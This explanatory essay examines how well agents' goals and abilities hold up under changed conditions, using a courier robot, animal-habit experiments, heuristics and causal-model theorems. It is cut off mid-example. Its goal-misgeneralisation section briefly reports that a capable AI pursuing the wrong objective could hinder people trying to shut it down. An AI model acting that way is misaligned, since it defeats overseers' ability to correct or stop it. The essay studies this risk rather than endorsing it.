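# Robustness of agents' goals and capacities when their circumstances change

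## What does it mean for an agent to be robust to change?

An agent is a system that chooses its actions for their expected effect on some goal. People and some computer programs are agents, and many animals seem to be. Most agents learn in one set of conditions and then act in another, because roads close, employers change their minds and bodies wear out. An agent is robust to change to the extent that it keeps doing well when its conditions change.

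*Robust Agents*, a reference page on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, informally describes robust agents as decision-makers who perform well in a variety of situations. It attributes their performance to coherent values and decision procedures, whereas other agents rely on instinct or folk wisdom. Evidence could count against this explanation. For example, an animal with good instincts may outlast a careful reasoner if its environment changes only in ways that its ancestors' environment did.

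A courier robot makes a convenient test case. It must bring medicine to a clinic by noon.

### Agents, goals and policies

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each situation and history. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as effectively as a valve, but it is not an agent by this definition, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider.

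Their smallest example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that switches to choosing left passes the test.

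The mouse passes if it knows that the cheese has moved. If the experimenter moves the cheese without the mouse knowing, even an ideal mouse turns right. So a system can fully satisfy the definition and still do badly when the world changes, because it doesn't know about the change.

If a heater is rewired so that it cools the room, its thermostat carries on as before, so it fails the test of adapting when its actions have different effects. Most reinforcement learning systems also fail this test once training ends and their policy is frozen. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They treat a trained policy and its training process the same way. On this view, much of the adaptability of simple systems belongs to whatever made them. A frozen policy can still produce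 flexible behaviour, because its inputs include what has happened so far. For example, a fixed rule can include an instruction to look for another way after three failures.

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it serves another goal. If the robot's final goal is to have the medicine at the clinic by noon, then crossing the bridge and charging its battery are instrumental goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, remarks that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals in light of new information, while its final goals can stay the same. The distinction affects how the robot treats a new order from the dispatcher. If its final goal is to do whatever the dispatcher asks, the order only gives it new instrumental goals, but if its final goal is this delivery, the order is an obstacle.

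A capacity is something an agent can do, such as plan, learn or notice a relevant fact. General reasoning is inference and planning that an agent can apply to situations for which it has no ready response. A robot with the stored instruction "if the bridge closes, take the north road" can handle a closed bridge without general reasoning. It needs general reasoning if the north road also floods and its programmers didn't anticipate that.

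### Four kinds of change

Suppose the bridge closes. This changes the environment but not the robot or its task. The robot now needs another way across the river.

The task itself changes if the dispatcher instead tells the robot to fetch blood samples from the clinic. The old route still works, but the robot needs an empty cold box and a plan for the trip back, and the noon deadline may no longer apply.

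The agent itself can also change, as when a robot's battery weakens. Every road on its map is still there, but some are now out of range. Even with a perfect map, a robot that relies on a year-old estimate of its range can run out of power before it reaches its destination.

The robot might also learn that the clinic has merged with a hospital. The merger may have happened months ago, in which case only the robot's understanding has changed this morning. "The clinic" in its instructions could now mean the old building, the hospital pharmacy or the ward where the patients have moved. The dispatcher can easily sort this out because they want the patients to get their medicine, but a robot with only the delivery instruction has no such purpose to guide it.

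Events do not always respect these divisions (a cold night both weakens the battery and ices the road), but they call for different repairs. They also show why "robust" means little by itself. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the word as machine-learning researchers use it, argue that a claim of robustness has four parts. It needs a target, which is the thing that should stay stable; a modifier, which is the thing that changes; a domain, which is the range of changes at issue; and a tolerance, which is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if, for every change $m$ in the domain $D_M$,

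$$d_T(T,\; T|_{do(M)=m}) \leq \alpha_T$$

where $d_T$ measures the distance between the target as it was and the target after someone sets $M$ to $m$, and $\alpha_T$ is the tolerance. For the robot, $T$ could be the arrival time, $M$ the state of the roads, $D_M$ the closure of any single road, and $\alpha_T$ twenty minutes. A detour of fifteen minutes is then within tolerance. A flood that closes two roads lies outside the domain, and a late arrival that day would not refute the claim.

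Freiesleben and Grote cite an AI system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. It did as well as certified specialists during training, but then could not grade many of the images that clinics in Thailand took in poor light. Such a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it acts is called a distributional shift.

When the system is an agent, the target has to be the result rather than the behaviour. An agent usually keeps its results stable by varying its behaviour. If the target were the robot's behaviour, the most robust robot would drive to the bridge every morning, even when the bridge is closed.

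### Three capacities that can fail separately

Suppose the council posts a notice at nine that the bridge is closed. One robot could plan a detour in a second and drive it, but it never looks at the notices, and it reaches the barrier at ten to twelve. It has missed a relevant fact, meaning one that could change what it should do if it knew it. Reading every notice wouldn't solve the problem, because the council may post hundreds of others that day. This is an example of what philosophers and AI researchers call the frame problem, the general difficulty of working out what an event changes without checking every belief.

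Another robot reads the notice at nine and would follow any route someone gave it. But its only instrumental goal is to cross the bridge, and it never forms a new one, such as catching the eleven o'clock ferry. So it waits at the barrier for the bridge to open.

A robot of a third design reads the notice and decides to take the ferry, but gets stuck against the loading ramp because it has only ever driven on level ground. It learned the relevant fact and formed a sensible goal, but could not carry it out.

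All three failures look the same to the clinic, which has no medicine at noon. But a better map would help none of the three robots, and more driving training would help only the one on the ramp. If we measure robustness only by deliveries, we can tell that something failed but not what.

### Robust ability and a robust goal

All three of those robots were aiming at the clinic. A robot could instead learn the goal of reaching a green sign, if the clinic was the only building with one on every training run. Nobody could have noticed this during training. But if the clinic later painted its sign a different colour and a garden centre with a green sign opened nearby, the robot would head for the garden centre.

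Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, separates two ways in which a trained system can do badly outside its training conditions. It may simply break, so that its abilities do not carry over. Or its abilities may carry over while it competently pursues an objective other than the one that its designers trained it for. Mikulik concludes that robustness has two axes, roughly ability and goal, where people had tended to treat it as one quantity. With the bridge closed and the green sign moved, there are four possible outcomes:

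| | The goal carries over | The goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **The ability carries over** | The robot finds another crossing and reaches the clinic by noon | The robot finds another crossing and delivers the medicine, punctually, to the garden centre |
| **The ability does not carry over** | The robot heads for the clinic and gets stuck at the barrier | The robot heads for the garden centre and gets stuck at the barrier |

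More robustness is therefore not always better. The dispatcher can still find the medicine on board the robot at the barrier, but the robot that kept its ability and lost the goal has given the medicine away. Mikulik adds a more serious case, in which a sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective hinders people who try to shut it down, and suggests that for some systems total confusion in new situations would be preferable. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new conditions is now usually called goal misgeneralisation. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, claims the first explicit experimental demonstrations of it.

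Mikulik concedes that neither axis yet has an obvious measure, so it is unclear how to tell the two failures apart in practice. William_S, a reader of the post, proposed measuring ability by inferring from the system's behaviour in the new conditions what it seems to be pursuing, then training a fresh system until it pursues that equally well and counting the training steps. The first step, however, assumes that behaviour reveals the goal.

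The discussion under *2-D Robustness* addresses that assumption directly. If a robot with a poor route-planner ends up at the barrier, an observer who assumes the planner is perfect will infer that the robot wanted to be there, so any failure of ability can be mistaken for a strange goal. The reply in the thread is that people usually have more evidence than the behaviour itself, and can run experiments such as further training or a different prompt. As a clear case of failing ability, one commenter cites robots that plan by searching through possible movements. These often do badly in new settings because the search is too hard, even though their designers wrote the goal in by hand. The reply about experiments seems right, since an observer could give the stuck robot a good route and see whether it drives to the clinic or to the garden centre. But a single failure that nobody can investigate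 may well stay ambiguous.

### Profiles of agency

"Ability" still covers a great deal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher that they updated in July 2026, divide agency into seven dimensions, each a matter of degree:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the surroundings, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
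2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals or values, and spending internal resources such as energy on them.
3. Expectation: putting an expected value on each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour by its expected value or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: detecting when a situation or outcome departs from expectation, and revising the expectation.
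7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

A system has a profile across these dimensions rather than a single score. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by moving around it, and switches itself on and off according to the dust level. Chai and Railton are willing to call both agents with low profiles. The stricter test in *Discovering Agents* might well exclude the vacuum cleaner, because if its motor were reversed so that it blew dust out, it would presumably run all day.

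Learning has a special place in the list because an agent often first notices a change when what happens differs from what it expected. Chai and Railton point out that acting on an expectation also tests it.

Chai and Railton's main claim about change is that wired-in responses involve a trade-off. Such responses demand less thought and can serve an agent well in recurring circumstances, but the more of its responses are wired in, the less an agent can adapt its perception, thinking, goals and actions, and the less it explores. Chai and Railton see a similar pattern in AI, where specialist systems are often more accurate and reliable within their own field but generalise poorly beyond it. They argue for the trade-off from general considerations and do not measure it, so its size remains an empirical question.

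In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung gives a rival list of five dimensions of agency (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, the last meaning the ability to act for reasons) and builds flexibility into several of them. Dung holds that a highly autonomous system relies more on what it has learned about the world and less on innate knowledge, and that planned behaviour counts towards agency only if the system learned how the means lead to the end. Dung also distinguishes habitual control, in which a system learns the value of actions, from goal-directed control, in which it represents outcomes and works out which action leads to the best one. The two accounts disagree about where agency begins, but both make learning and planning central, and an agent relies on these abilities when its circumstances change.

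### The digger wasp

The standard example of wired-in behaviour is a wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. In the usual telling, she never pulls it straight in, and one experimenter moved the cricket forty times with the same result. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story this way in 1963, and Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made it famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routine that looks intelligent.

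In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also tested wasps of the same species in another colony. After he had moved the cricket two or three times, the first wasp seized it by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. Fabre treated these wasps as exceptions. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related species, and their wasp broke the routine after four displacements on one day, four on the next and seven on the last. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, reports it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

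The largest test Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen positions between two and eight centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the loop and took the prey in from one of the new positions, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

Even the repetition may serve a purpose. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some digger wasps enter the burrow to turn round, so the visit is part of how they pull the prey in. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey keeps it from jamming in the tunnel. A wasp that stops repeating itself isn't necessarily reasoning, either. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends studied wasps of another genus, which repeated themselves up to twenty times before doing something different. He explained the change as a switch between behaviours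 that belong to the same internal state. One of Teschner's wasps is harder to explain that way. Her burrow was on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid off six times before she could grasp it. On the seventh attempt she took it by the middle, hauled it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned.

Baerends and his wife also studied how females feed their young in the same species that repeats its routine twenty times at the burrow entrance. Each female maintains several burrows at once, and on some visits she arrives without a caterpillar. Artificial plaster nests let the couple change what she found inside. She checked how much the larva had grown and how much food was left, then adjusted how many caterpillars she brought for the rest of that day and even the next.

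## When do habits and simple rules stop working?

A wasp that brings fewer caterpillars when the larder is full may partly understand what her larva needs, or she may have a longer stored routine that includes checking the larder. We can't tell which by watching her in familiar conditions, because a stored response and a computed one look the same as long as both work. Around 1980, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to distinguish the two kinds of response in rats.

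A habit is a stored response that a familiar situation sets off. An agent that plans instead chooses its response based on what it expects each action to bring about and how much it wants that result. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets, and an experimenter then makes the pellets disgusting. A rat that presses in order to get a pellet should stop, but a rat that presses out of habit should carry on, because the pellets affect its pressing only by having strengthened the response in the past.

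### Rats and spoiled pellets

In an experiment Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of pellet, while a second type arrived whatever they did. The experimenters then took the lever away, fed the rats one of the two types and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Soon the rats wouldn't eat that type. When the experimenters returned the lever, rats that had been made sick after eating the pellets they had worked for pressed it less than rats that had been made sick after eating the free ones. Sickness alone can't explain the difference, since both groups had been sick.

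The lever delivered no pellets during the test. If it had, a rat could have learned by pressing that the lever now brings something nasty, and even a rat acting only on habit would eventually have stopped. Without pellets, a rat will press less only if it combines two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings these pellets and that these pellets are now disgusting.

Adams then varied the amount of practice in a 1982 study. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses before he spoiled the pellets, and others made 500. The rats that had made 100 presses cut back, but those that had made 500 still pressed about as much as rats whose pellets were good, even after refusing to eat the spoiled ones.

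Whether a repeated action becomes a habit seems to depend on how predictable the reward is, as well as on the number of repetitions. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments from Bouton's laboratory in which rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the pellets were made unappealing, so the pressing had not become a habit. Rats with constant access to a working lever can form a habit in about 360 rewarded presses. In the tone experiment, a rat earned a pellet during only half of the tones. When Bouton's group ensured at least one pellet in every tone but kept the total number of rewards the same, the rats did form a habit.

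Bouton's explanation is that animals stop paying attention to an action once its reward is certain. But when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, rats formed a habit whether or not the reward was certain, and Bouton says he does not fully understand why. Still, if he is broadly right, an agent that has experienced some unpredictability should be slower to form habits, and so better able to adjust when a reward loses its value.

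Habits can also weaken when circumstances change. Moving a rat to a different box weakens its habit, and either a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make the rat sensitive again to the food pellet's value. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe a similar effect in people. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the habit did not predict how much of it they ate in a meeting room.

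This suggests that habits are most dangerous when a change is invisible. If the clinic stops needing the medicine but the courier robot's route looks the same, the familiar landmarks keep triggering deliveries, whereas an entirely unfamiliar route might contain nothing to trigger them.

### The mixed evidence on people

For years, the evidence that repetition makes people's behaviour inflexible came from a single experiment. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for snacks in a brain scanner. Some trained for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it had lost its appeal. Afterwards, people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

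De Wit and colleagues spent 2011 to 2016 trying to produce the same effect, and failed five times:

| What people did | People | Least and most training | How the result lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid an electric shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
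| Pressed a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | In a "stock market crash", some coins began to cost points |
| Pressed a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |
| Pressed a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |

In the shock experiment, people cut their responses to the now harmless signal by 74% on average, and their responses to the signal still linked to a shock by 2%. More training made no significant difference to this gap. In the noise experiment, people given 48 trials per signal differed from those given 4, which hints at an effect of training, but people given 96 trials did not differ from those given 4. Small samples probably don't explain the lack of a clear effect, because the groups were mostly larger than Tricomi's, and de Wit and colleagues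 chose group sizes that gave roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as hers.

The researchers interpret these failures cautiously. In all five experiments, people kept responding for worthless results, as they would out of habit, and did so particularly strongly in the two experiments with snacks. Three days may also be too short to form a new habit, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254.

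Two other teams repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found that extra training made no difference. But most participants in both groups kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack, so the teams concluded that a single day is enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that these people still wanted the snack. Someone who has eaten a bowl of crisps may be glad to win another bag for later.

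To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money, so that after the change, pressing one of the keys lost money. Of their 107 students, 71 adapted clearly, and most of the other 36 adapted somewhat. Students who had trained for three days were more likely to adapt clearly (40 of 52) than students who had trained for one (31 of 55), the reverse of what the habit theory predicts. The students who adapted least also tended to rate the losing outcome as more pleasant. The team found the same link when they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data, but the correlations were weak (0.20 and 0.28), so leftover wanting probably explains only some of the pressing. As with the robot stuck at the barrier, it was not possible to tell what these people wanted from their behaviour alone.

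Habits do show up in people when they have no time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people gave the old, wrong response when they had to answer fast and the correct one when they had a moment longer. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* describes, among other tasks, one in which habit appears only as a delay in choosing correctly after the change. The classic design has also now succeeded at least once. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports a phone game, played in daily life, in which longer training made people less sensitive to a loss of value. The most engaged players tended to stay flexible even though they had practised more.

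I think people store habitual responses, as rats do, but can usually override them when they have time and attention. An agent that has to act at once, or whose attention is elsewhere, is less able to do this.

### Model-free and model-based learning

Computer scientists similarly distinguish two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner keeps a running score for each action and chooses actions using only these scores. A model-based learner keeps a world model, which is information it can use to predict the effects of its actions, and recalculates the scores when it needs them. Researchers have proved theorems about how much of a world model an adaptable agent must have.

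The lever experiment shows the difference in a few lines. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* treats it as a chain of two actions: the rat presses the lever and then enters the food magazine, for a reward of 1. Poisoning the food changes that reward to −1. A model-based rat values the press by the best thing it could do next, which is either to collect the food or to leave it:

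$$Q(\text{press}) = \max(r_{\text{food}},\; 0)$$

Before the poisoning this is max(1, 0) = 1. Afterwards it is max(−1, 0) = 0, and the rat has no reason to press.

A model-free rat instead adjusts its score after each press, by a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the reward $G$ that followed and the score it had:

$$Q(\text{press}) \leftarrow Q(\text{press}) + \alpha\,[G - Q(\text{press})]$$

Long training brings the score close to 1. The poisoning happens away from the lever, so there is no press to learn from and the score stays there. It falls only when the rat presses the lever again and has a bad meal. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the rat eats every pellet it earns, it needs seven bad meals before the score drops below zero.

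Psychologists use a two-step choice to measure the two kinds of learning in people. In a simplified version, a person picks one of two doors. The left door leads to the red room with probability 0.7 and to the blue room with probability 0.3, and for the right door these probabilities are reversed. Each room sometimes contains a coin. Suppose all scores start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The person picks the left door, lands in the blue room, and finds a coin.

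A model-free learner credits the door it chose. The left door's score rises to 0.5, the right door's stays at 0, and it goes left again. A model-based learner credits the blue room, whose value rises to 0.5, and then asks which door is likelier to lead there:

$$Q(\text{left}) = 0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$$
$$Q(\text{right}) = 0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$$

So it switches to the right door, which it has never tried.

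If planning relies on model-based learning, people who show more of it should adapt better when a reward loses its value. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies that found this. In all three, model-free learning, which should be linked to habits, was unrelated to performance. In the phone-game study, however, model-free learning was associated with flexible behaviour, while model-based learning was associated with neither flexible behaviour nor habits. The two computations are certainly different, but it is doubtful that a person's model-free score on this task measures the strength of their habits.

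### The case for becoming a deliberate agent

The LessWrong idea of a robust agent extends the same contrast from small habits to a whole way of life. Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, gives its fullest statement in his essay *Being a Robust Agent* (2018). He starts from the view that people are by default a messy bundle of impulses, but can reflect on how they decide and arrive at better policies. He argues that this helps them succeed at new challenges in complicated domains.

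He does not think that everyone needs this. In the revised version of *Being a Robust Agent* he grants that following instinct or folk wisdom may be the most rational course if your goals are simple and well understood, if the social rules around you are clear, or if your situation is one that evolution prepared people for. He expects instinct and folk wisdom to fall short in five circumstances:

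- The environment is going to change, so that default strategies stop working.
- The plan is complicated, and nobody has folk wisdom about it.
- You have to coordinate with others where no reliable way of doing so exists.
- You know of some particular way in which instinct goes wrong.
- You want to do better than folk wisdom, perhaps because your competitors already follow it.

His remedy has four elements. The first is deliberate agency, which means choosing your goals and decision procedures instead of inheriting them. The second is a "gears-level" understanding of yourself, detailed enough to show how the parts affect each other. The third is coherence and consistency, so that your preferences don't conflict. The fourth is game-theoretic soundness, which means your strategies still work among confused allies and active opponents.

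Raemon warns that strategies you build from the ground up may at first do worse than the folk wisdom they replace, and he advises getting a job, some savings and some friends before trying. Building them also takes mental effort, a willingness to look odd and some stability. He has seen people try to rebuild their decision-making from scratch and end up hurting themselves.

The essay contains an argument and some examples, but no data. Zvi, a reviewer who had partly inspired it, knew of no better account of the idea but complained that the original version did not convey why it mattered. Raemon responded by adding a section arguing that almost anyone's environment is unpredictable enough for a coherent approach to be worthwhile. Unpredictability alone doesn't establish this, because it makes folk wisdom go out of date but also leaves careful reasoning with less evidence to work from.

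### Does consistency help?

Consistency is the most fully argued of the four elements. Raemon gives everyday examples. Someone who wants both to lose weight and to eat a lot of ice cream may find that they can't do both. Someone who makes long-term plans but wants to be free to abandon them will annoy the people they made the plans with. One reader applied the idea by resting on a planned rest day even when he felt like working, so that he could trust his agreements with himself.

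Philosophers and economists have a sharper argument, called the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap anything for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent pays 1 unit each time. It now has A again but is 3 units poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

The agent could escape by changing its preferences so that they no longer run in a circle, or it could keep them and remember what it has given up. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) discusses agents that follow a rule of this sort: never take an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. The agent in the example would still swap A for C, but it would then refuse B because it likes B less than A, which it gave up. It would pay 1 unit only once, for something it prefers,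 and its preferences would still run in a circle.

Thornley is mainly concerned with gaps in preferences. Suppose someone can't rank a trip to Rome against a trip to Paris, even if the Paris trip comes with £50. They might swap Paris plus £50 for Rome, then Rome for Paris alone, and so lose £50. The rule blocks the second swap. This person isn't fully coherent on the standard definition, which requires an agent to be able to rank any two options, but no trader can take their £50 this way.

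An agent with such a rule has arguably become consistent at the level of its policy, and that seems to be the level that counts. This fits Raemon's essay, since he asks for preferences that are consistent over time "or at least predictable". But consistency of policy is a much weaker requirement than a complete and tidy ranking of everything.

The money pump also has little to do with change, because the world stays the same while the agent loses money to a trader who knows its preferences. Consistency would have helped the rats with 500 presses, which were working for food they refused to eat. It would not help the robot that learned to head for green signs, because that robot can rank all its options with perfect consistency and still deliver the medicine to a garden centre. In a comment on the essay, Matt Goldenberg doubted coherence even as a personal aim, because he found that improving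 his life sometimes meant sacrificing coherence. Raemon replied that coherent agency is useful only in some cases and for some people.

### When simple rules do better

Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argue that ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) they discuss a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, you go through a list of clues, starting with the most reliable (is it a capital? does it have a top football team?), and decide by the first one that separates the two cities, ignoring the rest. Across 20 such problems, multiple regression, which uses every clue, fitted the known cases better, with 77% correct against 75%. On new cases take-the-best was more accurate, with 71% correct against 68%, and it required about a third as many clues.

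The explanation is statistical. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the error a method would make even with unlimited data, because it leaves something out. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the chance features of a particular sample. No method can remove the noise. A simple rule usually has more bias, but its variance is low because it has so little to fit. When data are scarce, the lower variance can outweigh the added bias.

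In textbook investment theory, an investor estimates each asset's average return and how the assets move together, then calculates the best mix. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 versions of this approach with the simple rule of putting an equal share into each asset. None of the 14 did consistently better than equal shares across seven sets of market data. For a group of US industry sectors, equal shares had a monthly return per unit of risk of 0.19. The calculated mix would have scored about 0.38 for an investor who knew the data in advance, but it scored 0.08 for one who had to estimate from past data.

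With 25 assets, the calculation needs estimates of 25 average returns and 325 measures of how the assets vary and move together. The optimiser gives the most weight to whichever asset looks best, which is often the one whose past returns were luckiest. DeMiguel and colleagues worked out that the basic textbook method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Raemon's deliberate agent accepts doing worse than folk wisdom for a while, but an investor with 25 assets would have to wait about 250 years for the textbook method to beat equal shares.

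Some economists dispute that calculation generally does worse than a simple rule. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, argue that the comparison favoured equal shares because it pushed the textbook method towards extreme bets, and they describe more cautious methods that do better. Those methods are also fairly simple, so their results weaken the case for equal shares more than the case against elaborate estimation.

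A rule can survive a change if it never relied on the thing that changed. The equal-shares rule uses no past returns, so a change in returns can't make it out of date. The rats' overtrained lever pressing is also simple, but it was learned from past rewards and fails when those rewards are no longer a guide.

The benefit of reasoning also depends on how far apart the options are. Suppose the courier robot can take either of two roads, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 32. Trip times on each road have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the robot tries each road four times and picks the one with the better average, it will pick the slower road about 39% of the time. Compared with choosing a road at random and sticking to it, measuring saves an average of 13 seconds a trip. If roadworks add 18 minutes to the slower road, the robot will pick the wrong road only about once in 400 times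 after the same eight trips, and measuring will save nearly ten minutes a trip.

Gigerenzer and Brighton's case for simple rules is strong when data are few and noisy, the options are close in value, and the change doesn't affect what the rule depends on. A fixed rule is also quick to apply, while the agent may not have time to replan. Raemon's case for replanning is stronger when an action no longer produces its result, when the result is no longer worth having, or when an opponent can learn the rule and exploit it. His case is weakest when the reason to replan is a wish to outperform folk wisdom, since investors who calculate their portfolios have the same wish.

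The two positions are closer than they look, because choosing a simple rule can itself be a deliberate decision. Raemon allows in the comments that someone might choose to copy the neighbours and not think too hard about it. That person still needs a way to tell when to stop copying. An investor who splits money equally among 25 companies can ignore most financial news, but not the news that one of them has forged its accounts. The investor needs no statistics to see what to do, but the rule doesn't take fraud into account, and following it would keep putting a twenty-fifth of the money into that company until the investor steps in.

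## What must an agent know in order to adapt?

The investor who sells shares in a company that forged its accounts is using knowledge of what causes what. Agents that adapt well often seem to have such knowledge, but the equal-shares rule did well without it, so it might be useful but not necessary. Since at least 1970, researchers have been trying to prove that it is necessary.

### The good regulator and Brooks's reply

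In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The title's claim became influential, but the theorem proves much less. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that it establishes only that some best possible regulator takes a definite action in each state of the system. People have interpreted this pairing of states with actions as a model, but the action can be the same in every state. For example, if a valve works best half open at every pressure, then a valve that has rusted half open is a perfect regulator, even though it isn't a model of the pipes.

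The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He held that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep observing and reacting to it instead of storing a description. A robot built this way has no map that could go out of date. Engineers have since trained model-free systems that handle a wide range of tasks, and Richens, Abel and colleagues grant in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that this success largely supports Brooks's view.

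A system may learn a model that nobody gave it. Richens and Everitt cite a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed a representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in training. This evidence comes from one system, so it leaves open whether every adaptable agent must learn something similar.

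### Causes and correlations

A causal model is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Suppose the courier robot can cross the river by the bridge or by a ferry. There is a football match on 30% of days, and matches cause traffic jams on the bridge. The chance of a jam is 0.8 with a match and 0.2 without one. The model multiplies these together:

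$$P(\text{match}, \text{jam}) = P(\text{match}) \times P(\text{jam} \mid \text{match})$$

We can't tell from counting days whether football matches cause traffic jams or jams cause matches. In this town, there is a match on 63% of the days with a jam and on 10% of the days without one. A model in which jams cause matches at those rates fits the records as well as one in which matches cause jams.

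The two models give different predictions when someone intervenes, that is, changes a variable from outside. To predict the result, you delete the changed variable's own factor from the product and keep the rest. If the police clear the bridge every morning, the true model still predicts a match on 30% of days, but the reversed model predicts one on only 10%. The difference could matter to the robot, because the fans also crowd the ferry.

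The other idea that the theorem needs is regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy. If $U$ is the agent's utility (a number for how good the result is), $\pi$ its policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy, then

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

If the ferry would save 9 minutes on average and the robot takes the bridge, its regret is 9 minutes. Regret can be low even when the result is bad. On a day when every route is slow, a robot that picks the fastest one has zero regret.

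### Choices that give away a causal model

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and keeps its regret low after any of a large set of interventions. The set includes forcing any variable to a value, shifting or relabelling its values, and choosing among such changes at random. The agent knows which intervention occurred but cannot retrain. They prove that if the agent's choices are optimal after every one of these interventions, its policy alone determines the causal model of everything that affects its utility, both the arrows and the probabilities.

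If the agent is not optimal, its policy determines an approximate causal model. When the regret is small, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and some weak arrows may be missing from the model. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out the best choice after any of these interventions, for this goal or any other that depends on the same variables.

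Their illustration is a doctor who decides whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have either of two diseases that nobody can observe directly. If a treatment cures one of the diseases, the doctor adjusts the prescribing, and an observer can learn about the diseases from the adjustment. The proof's simplest case has the same form, with two options and two hidden yes-or-no variables. So does the robot's choice of crossing, if it has to decide before it can see the traffic. Suppose the ferry saves or loses these amounts of time compared with the bridge:

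| | Jam on the bridge | No jam |
|---|---|---|
| **Match** | Saves 15 minutes | Loses 15 minutes |
| **No match** | Saves 20 minutes | Loses 10 minutes |

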